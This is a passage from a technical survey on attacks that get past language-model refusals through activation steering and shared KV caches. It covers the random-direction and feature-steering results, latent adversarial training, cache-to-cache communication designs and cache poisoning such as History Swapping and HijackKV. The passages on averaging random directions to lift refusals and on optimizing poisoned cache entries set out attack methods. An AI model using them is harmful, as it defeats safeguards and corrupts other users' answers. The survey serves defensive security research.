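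### Why safety training on text leaves gaps

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so text can put only 32,000 different vectors from a 4,096-dimensional space at any input position. Refusal training adjusts the model's behavior on sequences of those vectors and affects its behavior on other inputs only as a side effect.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the score 2x − y is above zero, where x measures how harmful the request is and y is some other property that is always near zero for text. A harmful request with x = 3 scores about 6, so the model refuses. The rule works on every training example, so the examples don't reveal that the coefficient of y is a mistake. An attacker who can write vectors sets y to 10, the score drops to −4, and the model complies. Real models are not linear, but their developers also cannot correct an error that no training text exposes.

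This explains why unsafe vectors can exist. Experiments with directions that nobody designed as attacks give some idea of how common they are.

### Random and harmless directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) used 100 harmful requests that the models they tested always refused without steering. They then steered a middle layer with 1,000 random directions, one at a time, at a strength that did little harm to general abilities. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%.

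They also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into components, many of them interpretable. The average was again 4.6%. Of these features, 817 made Llama comply with at least one harmful request, and 353 did so for at least five. The most effective feature worked on 35 requests, and the features that worked best represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity". The paper describes features as somewhat more dangerous than random directions, based on a test with a single request. The averages over all 100 requests show no difference, but the two kinds of vector were added at different layers, so these averages can't establish whether features are more dangerous.

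Refusals therefore survived about 95% of these changes, but an attacker can search for the exceptions. Korznikov and colleagues averaged a small number of random directions that had each made a model comply with the same request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. Falcon3-7B complied with 63.4% of them, compared with 5.7% under ordinary random steering. Llama-3.1-70B complied with about half, but on Qwen2.5-32B averaging weakened the attack.

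Vectors made for ordinary product purposes can have larger effects than random ones. Xiong and colleagues used harmless examples to build one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a data format. The first also increased compliance with harmful requests, which is unsurprising given its purpose. The JSON vector is stronger evidence because its purpose is unrelated to refusal.

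| Vector added | Model | Harmful compliance without it | With it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (average) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 4.6% | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Autoencoder features (average) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 4.6% | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Combined random directions | Falcon3-7B | 0% | 63.4% | Korznikov and colleagues |
| JSON format | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% | Xiong and colleagues |
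| Fewer unnecessary refusals | Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% | Xiong and colleagues |

The two studies used different requests and different automatic judges, so the table is a rough guide to size only.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as flattery and openness. When combined with simple jailbreak prompts, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it helped the attacker, with correlations of −0.92 or stronger. These correlations appear to rest on only about nine vectors per model, judging by the reported statistics. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and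 the refusal direction.

The two findings are compatible if overlap with the refusal direction is one cause among several. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from their vectors, the effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. Overlap can explain little of the effect of random directions, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.016. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses optimization to find and remove the part of a vector that damages safety while keeping its intended effect. This helps a developer whose own vector has an unwanted side effect, but a hostile sender would leave the damaging part in.

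### Latent adversarial training

If refusals fail because training covers only text, developers can train on altered activations too. In latent adversarial training, each step has two parts. First, a search finds a change δ to the activations, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the model behave as badly as possible. Then the developers update the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change:

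$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the part of the model below the altered layer, g is the part above it, y is the desired answer, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the model is from giving it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. They searched for changes that would make the model comply with a harmful request, and trained it to refuse anyway. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with R2D2, an earlier defense that optimizes hostile text during training, and the method needed orders of magnitude less computation. Much of this reduction comes from searching with gradients instead of trying out tokens.

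Those gains are against hostile text. They are much weaker evidence of protection against a sender who writes vectors directly, because training covers only changes up to length ε. In the earlier linear example, training might shrink the mistaken coefficient of y from −1 to −0.1. That would raise the threshold for a successful attack from y = 6 to y = 60, which an attacker with no size limit could still exceed. The receiver would also have to reject oversized vectors, and the model would have to resist every attack below the limit. Schwinn and colleagues were pessimistic about the second condition, because nearly a decade of research on continuous attacks had made neural networks only slightly more robust.

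Training models to detect steering has so far made them easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report when a concept vector had been added to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of unfamiliar concepts with no false alarms. But when five models were steered towards a wrong answer, the trained versions gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because the originals more often produced garbled text under strong steering, which counted as a failure for the attacker. Under steering, a trained Qwen2.5-32B complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. It also complied with 23% of them without steering, compared with 1% for the original, so the training itself had weakened its refusals.

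### When somebody else supplies the vectors

An obvious objection to most of this work is that it gives the attacker no new ability. Schwinn and colleagues assume an attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware, and Arditi and colleagues also needed full access to the model. Someone with that access can already fine-tune the refusals away or download a copy without them, though embedding attacks take less effort.

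The objection holds for a model on the attacker's own computer, but not when the attacker's vectors reach a model that someone else runs. That receiver may have access to its owner's files, tools and customers that the attacker's own copy lacks, and its refusals may protect them. If the receiver's weights are public, the attacker needs only a way to deliver the vectors.

Images already give attackers a way to influence the vectors a language model reads. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model reads alongside the text embeddings. An attacker can change pixels in steps too small for people to notice, and even a 336 × 336 picture contains about 2.7 million bits. Schwinn and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who found it difficult to attack such models through text but succeeded through images. The attacker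 has less freedom than with direct write access, because the encoder limits which vectors a picture can produce. But many widely used chatbots accept pictures, so anyone can send one.

Some services also let customers steer activations directly. Korznikov and colleagues tested a public interface from the company Goodfire, selecting the "brand identity" feature at its default strength. Llama-3.1-8B then answered two harmful requests it had previously refused. Their combined random directions also required no access to weights or gradients, only the ability to steer the model and read its output.

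An attacker may not need access to the running model, because users download steering vectors, and the datasets for computing them, from other people. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attacker who replaces 4% to 6% of the tokens in such a dataset. When a user computes a vector from the altered dataset and applies it to their model, the vector works as advertised on ordinary prompts, for example by making the model answer in bullet points, but the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

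## 2023 to 2026: Systems in which models pass hidden states to each other

When models pass hidden states to each other in normal operation, the system already has a way to deliver vectors to the receiver, so an attacker no longer needs to create one. How much control the attacker gains depends on how the system combines the sender's vectors with the receiver's own.

### Why developers want to skip the text

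When models exchange text, most of the delay comes from writing the message. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models that answered multiple-choice questions together. The whole exchange took 1,596 ms, of which 1,312 ms was the sender writing an average of 80 tokens. When the sender passed on its KV cache instead, the exchange took 445 ms, compared with 308 ms for the receiver working alone.

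Reading is also slow when conversations are long. A company may let a small model handle routine questions and pass difficult ones to a larger model, which then has to prefill the entire conversation. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, a study from NVIDIA, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-32B took 7.0 seconds to prefill 32,768 tokens.

### CIPHER: averaged embeddings

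*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) introduced CIPHER, a method that keeps the alternatives and probabilities that text leaves out. Two models debate a question without choosing tokens. At each step the sender computes a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, as usual. It then averages the embeddings E(v) of all tokens in those proportions:

$$\bar e=\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}p(v)\,E(v)$$

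The receiver gets these averages in place of the embeddings of a written message. If the sender's probabilities are 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "9", the receiver gets a vector between the two embeddings. The average uses the receiver's embeddings, so the models must share a vocabulary.

CIPHER improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3.5% over text debates. Ramesh and Li (2025) note in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* that it does not save computation, because it sends one vector for every token that a text debate would send.

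### Merging activations at a middle layer

Ramesh and Li's method sends a single activation. The sender processes its prompt up to layer 26 and stops, and the receiver processes its own prompt up to the same layer. The system then merges *a*, the sender's activation for its last token, into *b*, the receiver's activation for its last token. The receiver continues through its remaining layers and writes the answer. Ramesh and Li tested three merging rules: the sum *a* + *b*, the mean (*a* + *b*)/2, and replacing *b* with *a*.

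In one test, the sender's prompt stated that a person was at a certain landmark, and the receiver had to name the country. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver answered 2% of questions correctly without any message and 77% with a text message. It answered 71% correctly when the sender's vector was added to its own, 70% when the two were averaged and 83% when the sender's vector replaced its own. A single model that read both prompts reached 86%. One vector was therefore enough to convey where the person was.

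Llama-3.2-3B sent activations to Llama-3.1-8B on seven standard benchmarks. Replacement beat text debate on five, tied on one, and lost on the school mathematics test GSM8K, with 64% against 75%. The largest reported improvement, 27.0%, is a relative gain in formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. The method used less than a quarter of the computation. However, each test had only 100 questions. The smaller model alone also scored 0% on multiple-choice law questions, far below guessing, so the scoring probably rejected many answers for their format. Some of the gains may therefore be improvements in format only.

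### Cache-to-Cache: a trained fuser

Cache-to-Cache merges entire caches. Both models prefill the same question. The system matches each of the receiver's tokens with a sender token that covers the same text, and pairs the two models' layers starting from the last. At each pair of layers a small trained network, the fuser F, computes a correction from both caches. With the gate written separately, the fused cache at layer n is

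$$C_n^{\text{fused}}=C_n+g_n\,F_n\big(C_n,\,C^{\text{sender}}_{m(n)}\big)$$

where C_n is the receiver's own cache and m(n) is the sender layer paired with layer n. The gate g_n is 0 or 1 after training and switches the correction off or on for that layer. Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general examples, and left both models unchanged.

The receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 37.0% alone on four multiple-choice benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, it averaged 42.6% using text and 48.0% using Cache-to-Cache. Most of this gain did not require a different model, since using a copy of the receiver as the sender still gave 46.4%. Fine-tuning the receiver without any sender gave 41.5%. A stronger sender contributed more. With Qwen3-4B and a more complex fuser, the receiver's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Redux rose from 35.5% to 62.8%, compared with 71.4% for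 the sender alone. Fu and colleagues also describe cases where the sender's errors misled the receiver into a wrong answer.

Cache-to-Cache saves the time spent writing a message but doesn't reduce reading time, because the receiver still prefills the question. It also requires both models to read the same text. *Latent Cache Flow* relaxes this requirement by sending a compressed summary of what the receiver has not seen, and reduces the adapter from 956 MB to 13 MB.

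### LatentMAS: passing on the whole working cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, which first appeared in November 2025. It connects several copies of one model, so the caches need no translation. In one version, the copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

The planner reads the question and its role instructions, then runs up to 80 latent steps. In each step, the vector h from its last layer becomes its next input, without any choice of token. Last-layer vectors differ from embeddings, so a fixed matrix converts them first:

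$$e=hW_a,\qquad W_a\approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$$

Here W_in is the embedding table, W_out turns last-layer vectors into token scores, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that has none. The planner's cache then covers its instructions, the question and its latent steps. The system places this whole cache in front of the critic's at every layer. The critic runs its own latent steps and passes on the enlarged cache, and so on down to the solver, the only agent that writes text.

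Across six general and three reasoning benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model, but only 2.8% more accurate than the same team using text. It was about four times as fast as the text team, but its speed compared less favorably with that of a single model. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen3-8B scored 39.9% in 813 seconds alone, 45.5% in 854 seconds with LatentMAS, and 43.4% in 5,771 seconds as a text team.

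It is unclear how much the agents learn from one another. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined a four-agent system that passes hidden states and found that the agents carried largely the same information. Their hidden states indicated whether an answer was correct, but a single model's hidden states did so equally well. Even if the agents learn little from one another, an attacker needs only the shared cache. Researchers began attacking LatentMAS in May 2026.

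### DroidSpeak: variants of one base model

Companies often fine-tune one base model into several specialized models, whose caches have the same shape and similar contents. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets one of these models use another's cache. The receiver recomputes a few layers and reuses the rest. Compared with a system that shares nothing, this made prefill about 3.1 times as fast and raised throughput up to fourfold, with negligible loss of quality.

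### Mappers between different models

Models of different sizes need a mapper. Heo and colleagues fitted one in August 2026 without training a neural network. They ran both models on 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens and recorded the two caches. For each receiver layer, they selected the sender layers that best predicted it. They removed the position encoding from the keys, a rotation that depends on where a token stands in the text, and restored it after mapping. Then they fitted a separate linear map for the keys and the values of each attention head:

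$$\hat K=X_KW_K+b_K,\qquad \hat V=X_VW_V+b_V$$

X_K and X_V hold the sender's keys and values from the selected layers, and each b is a constant offset. Ridge regression gives each matrix W directly. With X as the sender's data and Y as the receiver's own keys or values, both centered on their averages,

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The small constant λ keeps the solution stable when sender layers carry overlapping information.

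With Qwen3-14B as the sender and Qwen3-32B as the receiver, one sender layer explained 56% of the variance in the receiver's keys and 32% in its values. Using several layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%. The table shows how much of its own accuracy the receiver kept in each pair of models. The middle column adjusts for correct guesses.

| Sender → receiver | Average accuracy kept, five benchmarks | Same, corrected for guessing | Kept on GSM8K |
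|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

Losses were severe in mathematics, where answers require several steps of reasoning, but the average does not show this. For the two worst pairs, replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised the accuracy retained on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 68.0% to 92.3% and from 58.7% to 95.5%. Variance explained predicted accuracy poorly across pairs. Whether the errors fell in directions that the receiver's attention uses mattered more. A map can therefore fit well on average and still lose a particular behavior. Studies in October and November 2026 tested whether refusals survive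 the mapping.

Estimates of the speed gain conflict. Heo and colleagues report that mapping about 8,000 tokens took 68 ms, compared with 1,155 ms for prefilling them again. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheBridge*, ran the same kind of mapper in a working server with the same two Qwen3 models, and at that length it took 2.8 times as long as prefilling. Their measurement included moving the cache and installing it in the receiver, and in one run 69% of the delay was spent waiting for data and confirmations. On 64 questions about long documents, the mapper kept only 60.6% of the receiver's accuracy, although this pair of models was the most successful in NVIDIA's tests.

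Qu and colleagues' CacheBridge reduced the computation by building each receiver head from only one sender head per selected layer. It also adjusted the value maps to bring the receiver's attention output closer to its native output. With faster transfer, CacheBridge cut the delay for 32,000-token histories to about a sixth of the time needed to prefill them again. It kept an average of 97.9% of native quality on chat and reasoning tasks.

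KV-Lingo, by Castin and colleagues, also starts with a linear fit, but then trains the maps so that the receiver's next-token probabilities match those it would produce from its own cache. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes both stages, and *CacheLink* (2026) also follows a ridge fit with a correction based on the receiver's behavior. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports a partial replication in which Qwen3-4B scored 0.686 on conversational questions with a cache translated from Qwen3-8B and 0.763 with its own. When two models alternated and the system retranslated the whole cache each time, the score fell to 0.283 by the fifth turn. Translating only the new segments gave a mean score of 0.621 over the five turns, close to the 0.650 from prefilling again.

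Those mappers connect models from the same family. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) introduced SwaT, which connects models from different families with a small transformer trained for less than one GPU-day. Across ten pairs, receivers averaged 92% to 143% of their own scores. The highest figure came from a weak receiver paired with a stronger sender. Although SwaT was trained only on English text, it also let a text-only receiver answer questions about images, so a sender can give a receiver information from inputs that the receiver cannot read itself.

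In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery and colleagues (2026) instead mapped several models into one shared space and found that soft prompts transfer between models through it. If hostile soft prompts transfer too, an attacker could optimize one on their own model without access to the receiver's weights. This risk is an inference from the result with useful prompts.

### What each merging rule leaves to the sender

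The studies that introduced these designs tested ordinary senders, whose hidden states come from reading a text. An attacker with write access can directly choose the values in the hidden states it sends. The last column of the table is an analysis of what the merging rules would allow that attacker to do, not an experimental result.

| How the system merges | Example | What the receiver still computes itself | What the attacker could set |
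|---|---|---|---|
| Averages embeddings | CIPHER | Every layer | Mixtures of real token embeddings |
| Replaces one activation | Activation merging | All but the upper layers at one prompt token | Most or all of one vector |
| Interpolates caches | CacheFuse | Its own share of each entry | Any entry, if nothing limits size |
| Adds a gated correction | Cache-to-Cache | Its complete original cache | Any correction the fuser can produce |
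| Puts entries in front | LatentMAS | Entries for its own prompt | All the earlier entries |
| Recomputes some layers | DroidSpeak | The recomputed layers | The reused layers |
| Replaces the context cache | NVIDIA's mapper, CacheBridge, SwaT, KV-Lingo | Tokens after the handoff | Any cache the mapper can produce |

CIPHER gives the attacker the least freedom if the sender supplies only probabilities and the system calculates the average embedding from them. No average can be longer than the longest real embedding, which rules out the very large vectors used in some soft-prompt attacks. But most mixtures correspond to no text, so the gaps in safety training remain. If the receiver accepts vectors directly from the sender, the limit on length no longer applies.

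Averaging looks safer than replacement because half of each number comes from the receiver. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, tested this with ordinary senders. His method, CacheFuse, mixes a sender entry s with a receiver entry r in the proportion θ:

$$c=(1-\theta)\,r+\theta s$$

With Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored 70.0% on MMLU-Redux with its own cache, 74.7% with an equal mixture of the two caches and 63.1% with only the sender's. In the other direction, the scores were 73.9%, 74.8% and 35.6%. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a trained projection. Replacing the receiver's cache gave an average of 20.7%, which is below chance, while adding a correction gave 44.9% and adding gates gave 48.0%. Ramesh and Li found that replacement worked best, but they replaced only one token's activation, and the receiver kept everything it had computed for earlier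 tokens.

These results concern accuracy. Against an attacker, averaging offers little protection by itself, because solving the equation for s gives

$$s=r+\frac{c-r}{\theta}$$

Suppose the receiver's entry is 2 and the attacker wants −8. With θ = 0.5, the attacker sends −18, and with θ = 0.1, −98. The attacker can make up for a smaller θ by sending a larger number. The attacker also has to know r, and any error in their estimate of r is multiplied by 1 − θ in the result. Averaging restricts the attacker's control when the system also limits the values s can take. If s may differ from r by at most 5, the sender can shift the entry by at most 5θ.

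In Cache-to-Cache, a closed gate fully protects a layer's cache from the sender. But training sets the gates to improve accuracy, and Fu and colleagues found that general-purpose training leaves them open in most layers. The fuser limits an attacker to the corrections that the fuser can produce, but it is differentiable, so an attacker with gradient access can search for harmful ones. Someone who writes to the cache after fusion bypasses both the fuser and the gates.

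LatentMAS leaves the receiver's own entries in the cache, but the sender's entries can take most of the attention away from them, as a trained prefix can. If the receiver processes its prompt after the sender's cache is in place, the receiver's entries also depend on the sender from the second layer up.

The layers that the receiver recomputes in DroidSpeak may also depend on the sender. To recompute a middle layer, the receiver needs that layer's input activations. It must either get them from the sender or run all the earlier layers itself, which would remove much of the saving in computation.

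A linear mapper gives an attacker control over at most as many independent dimensions as it has inputs. For each token, Qwen3-14B has 1,024 key numbers in each of its 40 layers, or 40,960 in total, while Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and needs 65,536. An attacker who writes the smaller model's cache can therefore control at most 40,960 independent dimensions of the larger model's keys. When the larger model sends to the smaller one, the mapper has more inputs than outputs, so the attacker may be able to produce any set of keys. Even in the restricted case, the attacker has far more freedom than with text. SwaT also rescales its output to match the typical size of the receiver's keys and values, which should block some oversized entries, although its developers added this step for accuracy.

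The designs that spare the receiver the most prefilling also leave it the least to check a received cache against. In Cache-to-Cache and CacheFuse, the receiver prefills the text and so has its own version of every cache entry. *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) translates some layers and has the receiver process the context again to build the others. This method retained 95.0% of native accuracy between different model families, but in Qu and colleagues' server it took about 11 times as long as an ordinary prefill. NVIDIA's mapper, CacheBridge, SwaT and KV-Lingo avoid prefilling the context, so the receiver has no native cache to compare with the one it receives.

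### From research to deployment

Reusing a cache within one model is routine. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) reports an average cache hit rate of 93% since these models launched, under widely used agent software. Passing caches between different models is still mostly research. CacheBridge runs in the serving engine SGLang, but its published results come from benchmark workloads. LatentMAS has public research code that works with vLLM. kvloom, a public implementation of another method for connecting different models, offers 30 trained translators, each for a specific sender, receiver and dataset. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) includes cache mapping in a proposed design for routing requests between models.

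None of these works reports a commercial service that passes caches between different models. Most of the experiments use open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Outside developers cannot use these methods through ordinary commercial interfaces, because those interfaces do not expose hidden states. A company that runs its own models has access to their hidden states and could add a mapper without its users noticing.

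## November 2025 to October 2026: Poisoned caches inside a single serving system

Serving software often stores the KV cache from one request and reuses it for another. The same model is the sender in the first request and the receiver in the second, with no mapper or fuser in between. An attacker who can overwrite the stored numbers can influence the second request. In July 2026, researchers showed that under some caching rules an ordinary user can also influence it just by sending text.

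### Overwriting the cache in the middle of an answer

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan, 2025) assumes an attacker who can write to the cache, either in storage or in transit between devices. In the attack, called History Swapping, the attacker first runs the model on a prompt about another topic and records the cache. While the model is answering the user, the attacker replaces the most recent part of its cache with entries from the recording, leaving the visible prompt unchanged.

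In every test, the user asked about making espresso, and the replacement cache data came from an explanation of how stars live and die. The researchers used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three output lengths. They made the swap 20%, 40% or 60% of the way through the planned output and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache. The swap covered all the layers, the first quarter or the last quarter. The answer clearly changed topic in 64 of the 324 configurations.

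All 64 topic changes came from runs that replaced every layer. The design implies 108 such runs, so the attack worked in about 59% of them, and it never worked in runs that replaced only a quarter of the layers. The paper's overall figure of 20% combines both kinds of run. Model size made little difference, with 14 to 18 topic changes per model.

The amount of cache replaced had an irregular effect. In one series with Qwen3-8B, after a 25% replacement, the model kept writing about coffee for some 800 tokens and then changed topic. At 50%, it repeated "1000" until it reached the length limit. At 75%, it switched to writing about stars immediately. Each result seems to come from a single run, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

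There is less evidence on timing, because the paper counts topic changes only by model and output length. In one example, overwriting the last quarter of the layers about 820 or 1,230 tokens into the answer made Qwen3-14B repeat items 6 to 8 of a numbered list, but overwriting them at about 410 tokens did not. The same change to the first quarter of the layers left the list intact.

The attacker's control was also incomplete. Even with 75% of the cache replaced, Qwen3-8B ended its answer about stars with a table on espresso, probably because the oldest part of the cache still held the user's request. The study used one prompt and one target topic, and changing the topic of an answer is much easier than planting a specific instruction.

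Other attacks damage the cache more directly. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheTrap, which flips bits in stored values to make a model misclassify its input, and malicious token injection, which adds noise to stored keys, rotates them or sets them to zero. Like History Swapping, both require access to the system's memory.

### Why identical text can have different cache entries

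A token's cache entries depend on the token and all the text before it. With exact-prefix reuse, the system loads a stored entry only if the new prompt has the same tokens from the beginning up to that point. The entry is then what the model would have computed anyway, no matter who sent the earlier request. vLLM enforces this with hashes, or short fingerprints of the text. It divides the text into blocks and uses each block's hash to compute the next block's hash, so a match covers all the preceding text.

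Users who share such a cache therefore cannot change one another's answers, although response times may reveal what someone else has sent. According to documentation from the AI company Weights & Biases, requests with identical prefixes may share a cache by default. Customers can prevent this by adding a "salt", a value that must also match.

Exact prefix matches are rare in some applications. For example, an assistant that retrieves documents for each question often places the same document after different text. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a production service in which exact-prefix caching could serve only 8% of requests.

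Position-independent reuse does not require the preceding text to match. The system stores the cache in chunks and loads a chunk's entries wherever its tokens appear again. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) simulated a workload in which some documents were much more popular than others. With the same amount of storage, position-independent reuse supplied 63.9% of tokens from the cache, compared with 3.3% for exact-prefix reuse.

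The problem is that the stored numbers still depend on the old preceding text. Suppose a prompt has two chunks, a greeting followed by a company's refund policy, and each chunk is a single token with a single number. The greeting is 4 and the policy is 2. In the first layer, the policy attends equally to the greeting and to itself, and the layer adds the result to the policy's own number:

$$2+\frac{4+2}{2}=5$$

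If an attacker's text with the number −20 comes first instead, the result is

$$2+\frac{-20+2}{2}=-7$$

The second layer computes the policy's key and value from this number. If the system stores the second version and later receives the greeting followed by the policy, the policy's tokens match, so the system uses −7 where the model would have computed 5. The attacker's text is no longer in the prompt, but its effect on the policy's cache entries remains.

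Ikeda and colleagues observed this effect while building their system. They gave the model a sentence stating a person's name, followed by another text, and stored only the second text's cache entries. When they reused these entries and asked for the name, the model gave the right one at least once in three attempts for 35 of 100 names. It never gave the right name when no name had come before the text. The stored text included a request to recall the name, which probably helped carry the name into the cache entries.

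### HijackKV: poisoning a text that other users will send

The attacker in HijackKV is an ordinary user of a service that shares a position-independent cache among its customers. The attacker chooses a text that other users are likely to include in their requests, such as a company's FAQ, and sends it to the service with a hostile passage in front. The service computes and stores cache entries for both. When another user's request contains the same text, the service loads the poisoned entries, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

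The attacker doesn't need write access. A filter would find nothing hostile in the victim's prompt, though it could still examine the attacker's own request. The attacker constructs the hostile passage by running a gradient-based search on a private copy of the model. Like the strongest attacker in Baser and colleagues' study, this attacker knows the receiver's weights but can submit only text.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each on 200 questions from each of four sets. By default, 30% of the victim's context came from the poisoned cache. In most tests the system also recomputed 10% of the reused entries in their new context, as developers already do to improve accuracy.

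The paper reports an average success rate of 94%, which matches the share of questions on which the model's answer changed at all. In about 90% of cases, the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The 90% figure is the better measure of control, because this kind of reuse changes answers even without an attacker. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, reuse with no attack and no recomputation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73% to 58%.

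The attack depended on optimizing the hostile passage. On HotpotQA, the optimized passage produced the chosen answer every time, while a random passage of the same length never did. A plain instruction to give that answer worked 17.5% of the time, and a longer passage of false information worked 23.5% of the time. The attack still succeeded 94% of the time when the researchers reworded the questions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording.

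The next table shows how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared under less favorable conditions. All results are for HotpotQA, with passages optimized on Llama-3.1-8B. The ranges cover the different reuse methods.

| Condition | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Default, no recomputation | 100% |
| Default, 10% of reused entries recomputed | 85–94% |
| Only 10% of the context from the poisoned cache | 53–81% |
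| 50% of reused entries recomputed | 31–49% |
| 1,024 unrelated tokens before the question | 48–63% |
| 2,048 unrelated tokens before the question | 46–48% |
| Receiver is Llama-3.3-70B | 35–38% |
| Receiver is Llama-3.2-3B | 42–46% |
| Receiver is Qwen3-4B | 9–14% |

The paper calls the third condition a 10% hit rate, meaning that a tenth of one victim's context came from the poisoned cache, not that a tenth of all requests used it. Nobody has measured how often real users would load a poisoned entry.

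The attack still changed most answers on every other receiver, without access to that model's weights, but it produced the chosen answer much less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that passages optimized on one model steer weaker models less precisely. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B are about equally accurate on the task, yet the attack produced the chosen answer at least three times as often on the Llama model.

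The main experiments also assume that the poisoned entry reaches the cache and stays there. The service may already have a clean entry for a very popular text, and other users may never send a rare text. The researchers therefore expect the attack to be most practical for moderately popular documents, code files and instructions for agents. They tested it on their own machines, not on a live service.

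It is unclear how many services are exposed. Zhang and colleagues write that LMCache, open-source caching software that works with vLLM, already offers position-independent reuse commercially. Ikeda and colleagues write that widely used serving engines, such as LMCache, do not yet support it.

### Recomputing entries or encoding documents separately

Recomputing more of the reused entries weakens HijackKV, but only gradually. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed 80% of them, the attacker's chosen answer still appeared 11.5% to 13% of the time. This took about 3.5 to 4 times as much computation as recomputing 20%, eliminating most of the saving from reuse.

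When the system recomputed at least 20% of the entries, choosing them at random stopped more attacks than either of the two published selection methods the researchers tested. Those methods try to restore accuracy, and the entries that matter most for accuracy are apparently not always the ones that carry the attack. An attacker who expects recomputation can allow for it during the search, which raised success by up to 19 percentage points. Two existing defenses that delete suspicious cache entries did worse than recomputation, and even when they deleted half of the cache, the attack succeeded 79% of the time.

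Zhang and colleagues advise operators to recompute the most influential entries and compress the less relevant ones, so that most of the cache comes from the user's own request. They also suggest refusing reuse when recomputed entries differ too much from the stored ones, but they did not test this. A suitable threshold may be hard to find, because ordinary reuse changed keys by about 50% and values by about 25% in their measurements.

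A more reliable solution is to encode each document separately before storing it, so that no user's text can affect its entries. Ikeda and colleagues adopted this design after they saw names reappear. A hostile document can still mislead the model through its own text, but it cannot alter another document's stored entries.

The drawback is lower accuracy on questions that combine several documents. When text was cached separately, the large open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.60 instead of 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.50 instead of 0.80 on 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar test. Its score on QASPER, where each question concerns a single paper, stayed at 0.42.

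*SAFE-KV* (Zhang, 2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on documents that had been encoded separately. The model gave the same answer as after a full prefill for only 47.2% of HotpotQA questions and 37.8% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions. Re-encoding the text from a selected document onwards raised both figures above 98%, but 93% to 95% of the context had to be re-encoded. A full prefill was the better choice for every workload in the study's speed tests.

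An operator could also keep each customer's cache separate, as vLLM's salt does for exact prefixes. This would stop one customer from using HijackKV against another, but customers could no longer share cached documents. Signing stored caches would not help, because the service itself computed the poisoned entries and would sign them as genuine.

### Keeping an answer after discarding its reasoning

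Some experimental systems store the cache of a model's past answers and load it when a similar question arrives. They may keep only the cache of the final response and discard that of the reasoning before it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, October 2026) showed that the discarded reasoning can still influence later answers, because the model computed the response's keys and values with that reasoning in its context.

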